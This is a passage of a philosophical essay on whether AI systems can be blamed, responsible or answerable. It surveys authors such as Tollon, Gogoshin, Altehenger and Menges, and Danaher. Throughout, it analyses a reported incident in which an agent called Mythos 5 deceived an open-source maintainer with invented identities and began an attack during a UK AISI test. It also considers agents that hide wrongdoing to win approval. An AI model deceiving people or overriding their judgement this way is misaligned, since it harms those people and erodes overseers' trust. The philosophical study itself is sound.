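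On attributability, Tollon says that machines care about nothing, and that any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. On answerability, he thinks AI systems cannot give a justification, which would have to appeal to standards outside the program. A diagnostic program may show a doctor which features of a scan led to its output, but he counts this as only a technical explanation.

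On accountability, Tollon distinguishes two kinds of anger. If a phone crashes as its owner is about to buy discounted running shoes, he may be angry about missing the offer, but it would be absurd to want revenge on the phone. Anger at a person who has slighted us is a complaint about poor regard, and Tollon defines regard as the ability to weigh other people's interests and take them into account. He argues that existing AI systems lack this ability, so they cannot show poor regard. He adds that they cannot take up the point of view of someone they have harmed.

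He made these claims about the systems of early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and some are now out of date, most clearly the one about explanations. A language model that declines to write a false reference can respond that the reference would mislead an employer, and it can defend or withdraw this answer if the user objects. The answer is a justification, though it may not describe what produced the refusal.

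The claim about interests is also doubtful now. Mythos 5 could often answer, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, and language models can compare different people's interests in their written reasoning. If this counts as weighing interests, then by Tollon's own argument, a system that can weigh a stranger's interests but disregards them shows the poor regard he says AI systems cannot show. If it does not count, Tollon needs to explain why, and he can no longer rely only on what systems cannot yet do.

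Nothing that models have learned to do since 2022 proves that they care about anything or are conscious, so his premises about caring and consciousness are as contestable as they were then. His remark about designers was never strong, because children also get many of their values from other people.

*Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argued that the participant stance is appropriate only if two parties can reason with each other and can both contest and shape the norms that bind them. It said that ChatGPT could act out such an exchange but lacked the understanding, consistency and embodied experience to take part in one. Models can now sustain much longer work and arguments, so the point about consistency is weaker than it was. Whether they understand the norms they discuss is still disputed.

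### What goes on inside

In Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, the AI assistant Winston arranges the public murder of its user, a technology billionaire, to draw the largest audience to his announcement. In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, Smith and Vickers (2021) think that Winston is not responsible because it lacks empathy and cannot grasp the moral significance of what it has done.

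One account follows Pamela Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, on which a responsible agent needs the capacities that members of the actual moral community ordinarily have. Such an agent must be able to feel reactive attitudes, to see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to them. On this account, a weak AI, which imitates human behaviour but has no will or inner life, is exempt from blame however good the imitation. A strong AI, which behaves as people do and has an inner life, can be as responsible as a person if it also has the right emotions, because being made of code is not a morally relevant difference.

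One worry about relying on ordinary capacities is that weak AI systems may soon outnumber people. Smith and Vickers answer that if 55 per cent of the world's population were three years old or younger, it would still be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder. This is surely right, but it suggests that the numbers are irrelevant to blame. A three-year-old is exempt because of what she cannot yet understand, however many other three-year-olds there are.

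Another worry is that nobody could tell a strong AI from a perfect mimic. Smith and Vickers reply that we cannot observe other people's minds directly either, and they recommend a healthy scepticism about any particular system. But some of our reasons for crediting other people with inner lives do not apply to language models. Other people have brains like ours, and they cried before they had heard anyone describe pain. A language model has learned from text written by people with feelings, so it would probably write fluently about resentment whether or not it felt any. In 2021, strong AI seemed "quite distant" to Smith and Vickers. AI systems have since come much closer to behaving like us, at least in writing, but it is as hard as it was then to establish whether they have inner lives.

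Gogoshin reports that some sceptics think a moral agent must act for the right reasons, and that this requires either consciousness or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral reasons. A system might have that ability without feeling anything, so what AI systems lack need not be consciousness. Consciousness is more plausibly required for accountability than for attributability. An unfeeling agent could have stable aims that its acts express, but if nothing had ever hurt it, it is hard to see how it could fully understand what the maintainer was angry about.

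Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a negative conclusion that does not depend on what models can do. He argues that exchanges between people and language models are one-sided, because only people judge whether an output is correct and answer for it, and the output has only the standing that people give it. In his view, making a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and penalise you. He accepts the results of experiments in which models described tendencies that researchers had trained into them, and sometimes detected ideas that a researcher had planted in their internal workings. But he denies that these results show a model has made a commitment, because holding a position is not an ability that a test could detect.

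This keeps the argument from becoming outdated but opens it to an objection. If standing depends on how people treat a system, the system may lack standing partly because nobody has granted it. A society's refusal to accept promises from its servants would not show that they were incapable of promising. Fenoglio could answer that the servants already held one another to their word, whereas language models have no such practice of their own. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such standing, so even on his view the exemption may not be permanent.

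### How much blame demands

Other philosophers think our practices can stretch to include AI systems. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, concedes that these systems are too different in kind from us to have the same sorts of responsibility as people. But he locates responsibility mainly in a community's relationships and practices, which can adapt, and our communities now include artificial agents. In related work that Gogoshin describes, he treats the three senses of responsibility separately, so a system that has the feature relevant to one sense can be responsible in that sense alone.

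Tigard's proposal is most concrete for answerability. Tollon reports that Tigard describes a "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise people's demands for answers and respond to them. For example, a streaming service might tell a viewer that it suggested a thriller because she had watched three others. Tollon allows that such answers might satisfy users but warns that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in how they designed the system.

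Even if people's attitudes can adapt, the adapted attitudes may not be fitting. Villagers might come to resent a river for its floods, but the river would still have shown them no disregard. If their attitude instead changed until it no longer attributed ill will to anything, it could fit the river, but it would not be resentment in Strawson's sense. Tigard concedes that AI systems cannot have the same sorts of responsibility as people, which suggests that he would accept this second kind of change.

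Gogoshin argues that an agent needs less to be a fitting target of blame than philosophers suppose. People cannot observe one another's motives. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, so a man who helps only because others are watching gets the same praise as one who helps out of kindness. They do ask why someone did wrong, but the answers are often rationalisations.

Blame also mainly affects behaviour. In Gogoshin's example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match at a sports bar. The friend's resentment hurts the man and gives him a reason to keep such promises in future, but it is not why breaking this one was wrong. Gogoshin concludes that the practice of blame requires only that its target can reliably behave as moral norms demand, and that a robot with this ability would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral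 community.

People judge motives as well as behaviour, even though they infer the motives from behaviour. A doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever is still treating the infection. When the woman in Strawson's example learns that the man trod on her hand while trying to help her, she stops resenting him, although what he did has not changed. People also think less of the helpful man once they find out that he was showing off. If people judged only behaviour, such discoveries would make little difference.

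The account also has the surprising implication that Mythos 5 may not be responsible for the attack. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the ability that makes people responsible. Mythos 5 began the attack in most of Anthropic's replays, so it did not reliably follow the norms in that situation. One could reply that it has the ability in general because it follows them in most other situations. Without some such reply, the only robots that count as responsible are those that people have the least cause to blame.

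Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt, suffer from condemnation or receive forgiveness, and that blaming them would therefore create a "blame vacuum". But victims already face something similar with some people, such as those with severe addictions or mental disorders, and institutions could help the victims and make amends on the wrongdoer's behalf. Gogoshin also relies on Angela Smith's distinction between being responsible and being someone whom others can appropriately blame. This distinction allows robots to be responsible even if others cannot appropriately blame them, but it leaves open whether the maintainer could fittingly resent one.

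### Corporations as a precedent

People already address blame to things that are not individual human beings. In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, suffered serious injuries during his forcible removal from a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him, which made the public angrier still. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, use the case to introduce an account of corporate responsibility based on Stephen Darwall's work. A corporation is responsible if it meets three conditions:

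- **Attitude:** other agents can form reactive attitudes towards it.
- **Address:** they can start a dialogue by expressing these attitudes to it.
- **Authority:** it can acknowledge other agents' moral authority. It must be able to recognise them as sources of moral reasons, give weight to those reasons because of who they came from, and respond appropriately.

Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any actual corporation meets these conditions. They illustrate the third condition with an example in which Jane accuses John of harassing her. John really acknowledges Jane's authority if he stops because she has a claim on how he treats her, but not if he stops because harassment is undesirable in general.

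A language model meets the Address Condition more easily than an airline, since it answers within seconds. The Authority Condition is much harder to assess. The Mythos 5 agent seems to have treated the maintainer's judgement as an obstacle, since it invented identities to get round it. But people often ignore authority that they are able to recognise, so this does not show that the agent cannot recognise it. Better evidence would come from testing whether a model gives a maintainer's "no" more weight than a passer-by's, even when nobody can enforce it. If it does, this would be some sign that it recognises authority. A model that obeys any instruction it finds on a web page is not recognising any particular person's authority.

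Amy Sepinwall and David Shoemaker object to blaming corporations on the grounds that corporations feel nothing. Sepinwall thinks we blame wrongdoers to make them feel the discomfort of guilt. Shoemaker thinks that when we blame in anger, we want the wrongdoer to feel remorse, which is the pain of seeing what one did from the victim's point of view. He argues that if the wrongdoer feels no such pain, the victim can never be sure that an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure of another human's sincerity either, and that a credible signal is the best anyone can hope for.

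This reply is less helpful for AI systems. A corporation's apology can be credible because some of the people who make it are ashamed and will have to face the victim. An AI system can easily produce a moving apology, but it has no members whose feelings could support its words. In *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, Knudsen (2025) claims that an agent is open to other people's demands only if it can sympathise with them, act on its sympathy and assess its own conduct through attitudes such as guilt. He adds that groups can exercise abilities like these only through the abilities of their members.

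Smith and Vickers also deny that the corporate case supports blaming existing AI systems. Deborah Tollefsen had argued that corporations can be morally responsible partly because they deliberate as groups. Smith and Vickers reply that existing systems can sort information but have no will and no grasp of normative considerations. Their claim about normative considerations is less secure than it was in 2021, for the same reason as Tollon's claim about weighing interests. But the corporate case still shows only that a target of blame need not be a single human being, not that blame could fit something with no human beings in it.

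### Williams's test applied to the agent

On Williams's account, blame also requires that the agent had a reason to act otherwise, and an agent can have every general capacity for responsibility without having that reason. Whether the Mythos 5 agent had a reason to leave the maintainer alone depends, on this account, on what was in its motivational set. Nobody knows what was in it, but we can work out what follows from different assumptions.

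Suppose the agent had some concern for the people it dealt with, including the maintainer. It could then have reasoned soundly that the maintainer was probably real, that the code would harm people, and that it should stop. If it concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated, sound deliberation could have corrected the mistake. It would therefore have had an internal reason to stop. The maintainer could appeal to the agent's own concerns by asking "How could you?", so addressed blame would still be possible.

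But Williams's condition is necessary for blame, not sufficient. A four-year-old who loves her brother has an internal reason not to bite him, but if she does, her parents do not resent her as they would an adult. Bagley's dilemma applies here too. If clearer thinking would have led the agent to stop, the agent needed correction, and hostility seems out of place.

Bagley's solution was that there may be no fact about what someone would conclude. AI systems look like good candidates for this because researchers can replay the same scene, which nobody can do with Henry Wilcox's quarrel with Margaret. In a minority of Anthropic's replays, the agent did not begin the attack. This doesn't show that its values were indeterminate, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the difference could be due to chance. For its values to be indeterminate in Bagley's sense, the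 agent would have to be able to reach both outcomes by sound reasoning from the same values. If it attacks only when it has wrongly persuaded itself that nobody is real, then the outcomes differ because it reasons badly in some replays.

Suppose instead that the agent had no concern for the maintainer but sought approval. This is plausible because developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that people or automated graders rate highly. The agent would then resemble the man who barged into his colleague's office. But he wanted the respect of the person who blamed him, while the agent might want approval only from whoever set or scored its task, and the maintainer did neither. In that case, the maintainer's anger would give the agent a reason to stop only if the people whose approval it wanted were angry too.

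Seeking approval is also less likely to lead an agent like this to behave well than it is to lead a colleague to. The colleague has to behave well for years among people who know him, and over that time he may come to care about their privacy for its own sake. An agent that deals with a stranger once can win approval by hiding what it is doing, and reproach might only teach it to hide better. Proleptic blame is possible on this supposition, but it would be the kind that Bagley calls punitive, which can make the agent comply but not recognize that it did wrong.

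Now suppose that the agent cared neither about the maintainer nor about anyone's opinion. It would be a hard case in Tsai's strict sense, and on Williams's account only appraisal would remain. People could accurately call the agent deceptive and dangerous. "Callous" is less certain, because it implies that the agent disregarded the maintainer's interests, and Dana Nelkin would say an agent cannot disregard interests it is unable to see as reasons. On Matthew Talbert's view, the maintainer could still protest. The Blog of the APA proposes a third stance, between the participant and the objective, that would suit this case. It allows appraisal and some personal involvement, much like a person's moral response to a video game, without treating the machine as fully responsible.

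These suppositions all assume that the agent had motives of some kind. If talk of its goals is only a convenient way to predict a program's behavior, then S is empty and the agent had no reason to do anything. Calling it "deceptive" would then mean roughly that it can mislead people without intending to, as a calm sea can.

The agent's conduct towards the maintainer fits all of these possibilities. It could have complained about an unfair warning because it had some muddled concern for people, because it wanted approval, or because it wanted only to get the code accepted. Researchers can hope to tell these motives apart only by varying the circumstances, such as who is watching and who will get hurt.

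### Who would receive the blame

Someone who blames a human wrongdoer usually knows whom to address, but this is much less obvious with an AI system. Mythos 5 is a large set of numbers, called weights, that its developer set in training, and a company can run many copies from the same weights at once. The maintainer dealt with one run. Other copies may have been doing different work at the time and had no part in the deception, although they share the tendency that led to it. "Prone to deceive" therefore appraises the model, but a single run told the lies. With a human liar, the same individual has the tendency and tells the lies.

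Knudsen describes two ways of addressing a group. Someone who demands an apology on a company's Facebook page addresses the company in the singular, and her demand succeeds only if the company takes it up through its decision-making procedure. Someone who tells his family "Y'all owe me an apology!" addresses them in the plural, and he may want an apology from each of them or a joint one. Copies of a model fit neither pattern. They have no common procedure for taking up a complaint, and they do not act together unless someone connects them. They are more like identical twins who have never met, one of whom has done something wrong.

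The run may also be over before anyone works out what happened. A language model does not remember a session unless someone stores a record and makes it available later. Resentment may still be fitting after the run has ended, since people can fittingly resent the dead, but nobody is left to reply to it. Strawson thought that asking for forgiveness involves disowning one's attitude for the future, which a run that is about to end can hardly do.

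An operator could give a new copy of an AI system the record of what an earlier copy did, and the new copy might well write an apology. By comparison, a man who was too drunk to remember insulting a guest is ashamed when his friends tell him, because he did it and will have to face the guest again. The new copy has the same dispositions as the earlier one, but it is unclear whether it would be apologising for what it did itself or expressing regret about what a different copy did.

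It is also unclear which character would be apologising. A language model can write as a patient teacher, as the villain of a story, or as two bystanders in an argument about code. People don't blame an actor for Iago's lies, but they do blame a confidence trickster for the lies of a character he has invented, because he has purposes of his own. The maintainer's case looks more like the trickster's, since nobody told the agent to lie and its false identities helped it press for the code. But the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be may also be only a character. If so, S may belong to the character and not to the model, and the same model could have a reason to be honest in one role and none in another.

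A human wrongdoer who takes blame seriously has to change himself, whereas a developer can change an AI system by retraining it. The developer adjusts the weights until the model's conduct improves, whether or not the model has recognised that it did anything wrong. This seems similar to the pill that Williams refused to count as deliberation. Upbringing is partly similar to retraining, because parents also shape values that a child did not choose. But a scolding is meant to work by making the child understand it, and when she is older she can reject what her parents taught her.

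Some philosophers go further and compare a machine whose makers chose its beliefs and desires to a victim of covert manipulation. The comparison is most convincing for traits the makers chose deliberately. It is less convincing when Anthropic's model deceives strangers, because Anthropic presumably did not want it to.

Morrison and colleagues argue that people can address blame to a corporation only if there is a forum for it that is connected to how the corporation makes decisions. The maintainer could reproach the running agent, which could reply but could not change how later runs behave. Changing the weights would affect later runs, but the weights are a file, which nobody can reproach. Anthropic could read the complaint and act on it, but did not write the lies.

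One could treat the model and its developer as a single target of blame, as the public held United Airlines to account for what happened on one of its flights. A company keeps records, has staff who can make amends, and can decide to do better. But the maintainer would then be blaming a corporation that includes an AI system, and that blame could be fitting even if the system had no motives.

Some of these differences need not last. An operator could run one copy of a model for years under one name and give it a record of everyone it had dealt with. The maintainer could go back to it a month later, and it could explain what it had done. Whether it cared about the maintainer would still be uncertain, and its developer could still change its answer overnight.

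## What blaming an AI system could achieve

Even if blame does not fit an AI system, it might still do some good. Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether blaming AI systems makes sense from whether any of them is blameworthy. They conclude that people have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh, and they think people might have this reason even if no AI system is ever blameworthy.

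### The argument from functions

The argument has two premises. The first is that blame has several valuable functions, by which Altehenger and Menges mean good effects. The second is that if blaming a new kind of target would still have enough of these effects, people have a pro tanto reason to blame it. The argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of blame, so open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online all count as blame.

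Strawson and Darwall thought that good effects are the wrong kind of reason for blame. This doesn't refute Altehenger and Menges, who do not claim that blame is fitting because it is useful. But the usefulness of blame is hard to act on, because people usually can't make themselves resent something for that reason. They can, however, say angry things, or stop trying to talk themselves out of anger they already feel.

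Altehenger and Menges consider six functions of blame, and think that AI systems are a serious obstacle only to retribution.

### Retribution and changing behaviour

Retribution means giving the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges doubt both that a guilty party's suffering is good in itself and that blame could make an AI system suffer.

Changing the target's behaviour is more promising, and Altehenger and Menges describe two ways this could work. An AI system might detect that people had blamed it and alert a human supervisor, who would decide whether the complaints were justified and adjust its priorities. Or developers might train the system on a large database of examples of blame, after which it could learn from new ones by itself. Altehenger and Menges expect AI systems to respond to blame better than people, who may accept a criticism and then fail to act on it, or may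 blame someone else. They think a well-programmed system could avoid both. The Mythos 5 agent, though, responded to a warning by complaining. They could say it was not well programmed, but then we learn little from their claim about the systems that people actually have to deal with.

It is doubtful whether blame used in this way is addressed to the system. When a supervisor reviews the complaints, they are addressed to him, as a complaint about a barking dog is addressed to its owner. When the system learns from blame directly, the blame reaches it, but the content of the blame may not matter. If developers could replace every reproach with a score from one to ten and get the same result, the reproaches were only a training signal. Blame would come closer to being addressed to the system if its content made a difference. For example, a system reproached for deceiving a maintainer might stop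 deceiving other people too, and might object if the accusation were false. Even then, it might only have learned what people call deception, without recognising that anyone had a claim on it.

Blame may also lead people to care more about avoiding it than about the reasons behind it, Gogoshin (2024) argues in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a penalty. The same could happen to an AI system that learned from blame.

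### Conversation, protest and signalling

Blame can start a moral conversation. If a woman tells her friend that the friend's joke about her was mean, the friend can explain herself and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubted that AI systems at the time could take part in such a conversation, because the systems could not explain how they reached their decisions. But they argue that the wrongdoer need not take part. People still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, although the dead can't answer, because the discussion helps the living understand moral reasons and avoid similar wrongs. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. People can discuss what is wrong with the car's priorities even if the car cannot join in.

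They say much the same about protest, which Talbert thought could justify blaming psychopaths. By blaming the car, pedestrians stand up for their own safety, whether or not the car understands them. Blame also shows onlookers what the blamer is committed to. If a robot waiter serves white customers before others, a diner who angrily objects shows the others that she is on their side.

People get all of these benefits from one another, so it isn't clear that they need to blame the machine. After an earthquake destroys badly built flats, the survivors may argue for years about what went wrong, march in protest and show solidarity with the bereaved, but they don't blame the earthquake. Pedestrians could likewise protest about what happened on the road, or about the company's decision to sell the car.

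Altehenger and Menges can reply that the car, unlike an earthquake, has goals, and that pedestrians object to those goals. This is a good reason to criticise the car's goals and not only the accident. But saying that the car has bad priorities is a way of appraising it, and pedestrians can do this, even loudly, without resenting the car or demanding anything from it.

The comparison with slaveholders shows that a moral conversation can go on without the wrongdoer being present, but in that case there was still a wrongdoer. Slaveholders were people, and many of them could have seen that what they did was wrong. We learn from discussing them partly because we might fail to see something similar ourselves. People could also learn something from the car by asking what they would think of a human driver with the same priorities. They wouldn't have to blame the car to do this, just as children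 can learn about greed from fables about foxes without blaming a fox.

Altehenger and Menges say that blame is informative as a signal partly because it is almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. But a diner who blamed the robot because she had decided that doing so would be useful would not be reacting automatically. She would also risk less than someone who confronts a colleague about a racist joke, since the colleague may retaliate and turn others against the person who spoke up. Her anger at the robot is therefore weaker evidence of what she would do if the waiter were human.

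### Managing relationships

The sixth function comes from Scanlon, who understands blame as revising a relationship that someone's attitudes have impaired. Altehenger and Menges point out that, for Scanlon, a party to a relationship only has to be able to make decisions and to conform to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. They think many AI systems can do this.

Altehenger and Menges use the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who believes that a butler should take the utmost care over the staff plan. Suppose his employer finds that Stevens has become careless and gives the task to someone else. Then suppose that an AI system has replaced Stevens, and that its users have trained it to put the staff plan before searching the internet for bargains. It works well for a long time, but then begins to put the bargains first,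 and its faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order another. Altehenger and Menges think the users' response is very similar to the employer's.

It is also similar to replacing a dishwasher that has started to leave food on the plates. Altehenger and Menges could answer that the users had expectations about the AI system's priorities, whereas a dishwasher has no priorities. But this answer doesn't cover another of their examples, in which an AI system tries to spend donations as efficiently as possible but chooses a programme that turns out to be very inefficient. If the director of a charity made the same honest mistake, donors might well want a new director, but they would have little reason to blame the old one. Criticising the product's performance seems to achieve everything the users need.

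Altehenger and Menges also mention pets and companion robots. If a companion robot harms its owner, the owner may want to spend less time with it. This is closer to what happens between friends, because the owner wanted the relationship for its own sake. But a person who avoids a dog that bites may only be acting out of caution. It is also still disputed whether the robot ever had attitudes that could impair a relationship.

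### Whether blame could harm an AI system

Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy. In a later paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, because their behaviour can show their quality of will. But the earlier argument is meant to work even if AI systems are not blameworthy. Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair, and Altehenger and Menges attribute the unfairness to the harm that blame does. If blame cannot harm an AI system, this objection does not apply, and blaming the system would still have its good effects.

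Altehenger and Menges think that something is harmful only if it causes painful experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or lowers someone's quality of life. Current AI systems plausibly aren't conscious, so blame cannot cause them pain. The systems may have desires, but Altehenger and Menges think it would be too anthropomorphic to assume that blame generally frustrates those desires. They add that it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to have interests or a quality of life. They admit that this argument is sketchy.

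The step about desires is open to question, because developers can train a system to seek approval, and blame would then frustrate that desire. But it isn't obvious that frustrating a desire harms something that feels nothing. A chess program has the goal of winning, and nobody thinks it is cruel to beat it. So the argument depends mainly on the claim that AI systems have no experiences. Evidence that they are capable agents doesn't settle whether they have experiences because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out, agency does not automatically imply experience or welfare.

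If it is uncertain whether an AI system has experiences, the worry about unfairness still applies, but less strongly. Someone who doesn't know whether a cardboard box contains a kitten has a reason not to kick it, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely the kitten is and on what kicking the box would achieve. Hostile blame that reaches an AI system might similarly harm it, and a developer who trained a model on reproaches might repeat the harm a vast number of times. If neutral corrections would work as well, the developer should prefer them. The risk doesn't arise when pedestrians complain about a car among themselves, because their blame never reaches the car.

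Being able to suffer would not make an AI system blameworthy either. An infant can suffer from an adult's anger long before she can understand it. If an AI system could likewise suffer from blame without understanding it, blaming it would be cruel as well as unfitting.

### Responsibility gaps and retribution gaps

Blaming a machine is appealing partly because there may be nobody else to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because they can cause harm without being responsible agents, while their makers may be unable to foresee or control what they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow as saying that we could insist on holding the officer who orders the weapons' use responsible, but that the officer would then sometimes answer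 for actions they had no control over.

In an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguished two kinds of gap. One concerns compensation and is fairly easy to fill, because the law can make manufacturers pay even when they are not at fault, or a social insurance fund can pay the victims. The other, which he calls the retribution gap, is harder to fill. It arises when people look for someone who deserves to be punished for a harm and find nobody. Robots will cause more harm as they do more, but they probably lack the mental capacities that deserving punishment requires. Their makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and even if they are partly at fault, the blame may be slight and shared among a large team.

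Danaher concedes that this need not trouble a strict retributivist, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He is more concerned that people may scapegoat someone who doesn't deserve punishment. Kraaijeveld (2020), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies with a debunking argument meant to undermine the intuitions behind the wish for retribution. If the argument succeeds, there is less reason to satisfy that wish.

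Blaming the machine would not really fill the retribution gap. Danaher recalls an episode of the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. People might get similar satisfaction from punishing robots, but Danaher says they would only be tricking themselves into believing they had found a deserving target. Altehenger and Menges have to agree, since they think blaming AI systems cannot serve retribution.

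Danaher also considers making a company's senior managers responsible for its robots, as military commanders are for their troops. Managers would know this before they released a robot, which would encourage them to be careful and make it fairer to blame them afterwards. He thinks this might fill the gap, though he sees several pitfalls. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) instead recommends finding ways to hold the AI system or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. This could secure compensation for victims, but it would not show that the system deserved resentment.

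### Whether blaming the machine shields its makers

The main objection to blaming AI systems is that it distracts from the people who built or deployed them. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more we humanise these systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to avoid responsibility. Danaher cites experiments suggesting that people blame robots more if the robots look human or don't explain what they are doing. A company could therefore protect itself by building robots that attract blame.

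Altehenger and Menges accept the worry that blaming an AI system could shield the company behind it. They reply that they have defended only a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, so the danger of shielding a company may sometimes outweigh the benefits. This is true, but it makes their conclusion rather modest, because people have a pro tanto reason to do almost anything that has good effects.

They add that sometimes there is no blameworthy person or company to shield. But people may be unable to tell when this is so, and a company has an interest in persuading them that nobody was at fault. Someone who knew only what the Mythos 5 agent had done might have thought that it had surprised everyone, but UK AISI's report showed how much the choices of UK AISI staff had contributed to what it did.

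Altehenger and Menges think there can be sufficient reason to blame the machine on the spot even when someone else is to blame, because the real culprit may be unavailable and the victim may need support immediately. The diner might have to respond to the robot waiter while its designers are in another country. But she could instead tell the customers it had ignored that this was wrong, and call the manager. That would support them at least as well, and the complaint would reach someone who could act on it.

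How far people actually shift blame is a separate question. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still tended to hold developers causally responsible when an AI system had the leading role.

### Blame as a diagnostic signal

Public anger at an AI system could also help investigators find the people who are responsible. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, say that AI systems cannot be responsible, but that institutions should treat blame directed at these systems as evidence of what went wrong.

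In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90 per cent of the time and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions, using the algorithm only as a guide.

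Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint about AI systems:

- People may say that they don't understand how the system works, which suggests that its makers should make it more transparent.
- They may say that the system overruled them or that they could not intervene, which suggests that it has taken too much authority from human beings.
- They may condemn what the system did as unethical or dangerous, which suggests that its design or use has broken a shared norm and that a technical repair may not be enough.

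Blaming an AI system could give a regulator useful information, but that isn't a reason to blame it, because a complaint without blame can supply much the same information. For example, a patient can say "The system refused treatment that my doctor had approved" instead of calling the system heartless. Blame may also mislead if it depends on how human a machine looks.

Treating blame as data also carries some danger. A widow who says an algorithm was cruel to her husband is making an accusation, and she may expect an answer. An official who only classifies her complaint takes something like the objective attitude towards her, because he treats what she says as a symptom. Killoran and Park want institutions to act on such complaints, which would be part of an answer, but someone would still have to tell her who made the decision and why.

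### When blame follows power

Blame is a poor guide to wrongdoing if it depends on who people think is entitled to complain. Stedtler and Leventi argue in *Who is responsible?* (2025) that Strawson's followers have often assumed an ideal world in which everyone can demand respect and expect to receive it. If a man steps on a woman's foot and doesn't apologise, she may learn only that she is someone others can disrespect. Drawing on the philosophers Kate Manne and Michelle Ciurria, Stedtler and Leventi say that reactive attitudes often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in their expected roles.

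Stedtler and Leventi think that people may extend these habits to robots. In one experiment they cite, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but did not like female robots that did the same. In another, adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions, but liked a male robot more. Journalists have called Amazon's voice assistant Alexa "hysterical" when it malfunctions. Stedtler and Leventi fear that people will carry such reactions over into their treatment of women, and they cite evidence that the way people treat robots can influence how they treat human beings afterwards.

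The two experiments measured liking, so they don't show that people blame female robots more for the same error. But they do suggest a drawback that Altehenger and Menges leave out. A man who berates a female-voiced assistant for answering back may be very effective at signaling his commitment to a norm that women should be obliging. If the reason to blame AI systems is the effects of doing so, effects like this count against blaming them.

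A Strawsonian can say that such anger is unfitting by the standards of the practice of blame itself, because a justified refusal shows no ill will. This explains what is wrong with the anger but doesn't make it less common. People who deliberately extended blame to AI systems would be extending the existing practice, including its prejudices.

### Doing without blame

In a 2024 paper, Gogoshin goes further and proposes relying on blame much less with humans too. Gogoshin had argued in 2021 that a robot able to follow moral norms reliably would be a responsible agent. In the later paper, Gogoshin assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in the sense of deserving blame, but argues that this matters less than people suppose. According to Gogoshin, blame mainly serves to make people behave responsibly and repair the harm they have done, and it is often bad at both. For example, it can make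 change harder for people with addictions.

Gogoshin takes an alternative from the philosopher Bruce Waller, who describes how Toyota used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes. Workers hid small faults, which grew into large ones. The company later began to value reports of faults and to look for causes beyond the individual worker, and according to Waller the quality of its cars improved greatly. He says errors also fell sharply when air traffic control adopted the same approach.

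Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should share control before anyone deploys it. They would need to know what the system does and how often it fails, and to agree that its role is necessary and benefits the public. Having accepted these risks together, they could then treat a failure as something to learn from.

A consequentialist will ask why people should give up blame if it has good effects. Gogoshin replies that people can get the effects that matter in other ways, and that blaming AI systems is ineffectual anyway because we cannot legitimately hold them responsible. The second point is doubtful, since anger at a self-driving car could influence other people whether or not the car is responsible. The first is more persuasive, but it depends on having an alternative that works. Toyota wanted to find its faults, whereas a company that expects a lawsuit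 may prefer to hide them. If nobody blames that company for releasing a dangerous system, it also has one less reason to be careful. Gogoshin allows that people may still want to hold one another to account for some mistakes.

UK AISI published what it had done wrong, which is the kind of openness Gogoshin hopes to encourage. But the open-source maintainer had not agreed to the test, so the shared consent Gogoshin asks for was missing.

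## Experiments on how people blame machines

Many people will blame a machine when a researcher asks them about it, whether or not there is a good reason to. Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, or short invented stories. In a typical experiment, some participants read that a human driver ran over a pedestrian, and others read the same story with a self-driving system in the human's place. Everyone then rates how much blame the driver deserves, perhaps from 0 to 100. If the stories are otherwise identical, any difference between the average ratings should be due to whether the driver is a human or a machine.

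### The path model of blame

In 2014 the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed the path model of blame. According to the model, people decide whether and how much to blame someone by asking a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. Suppose a dog dies after eating a house guest's chocolate. If the guest did not cause the death, people don't blame her. If she did, they ask whether she caused it intentionally, and if so, what her reasons were. If it was an accident, they ask whether she had an obligation to prevent it (perhaps the owner had warned her about leaving food out) and whether she was able to. They blame her most for the accident if she both should and could have prevented it.

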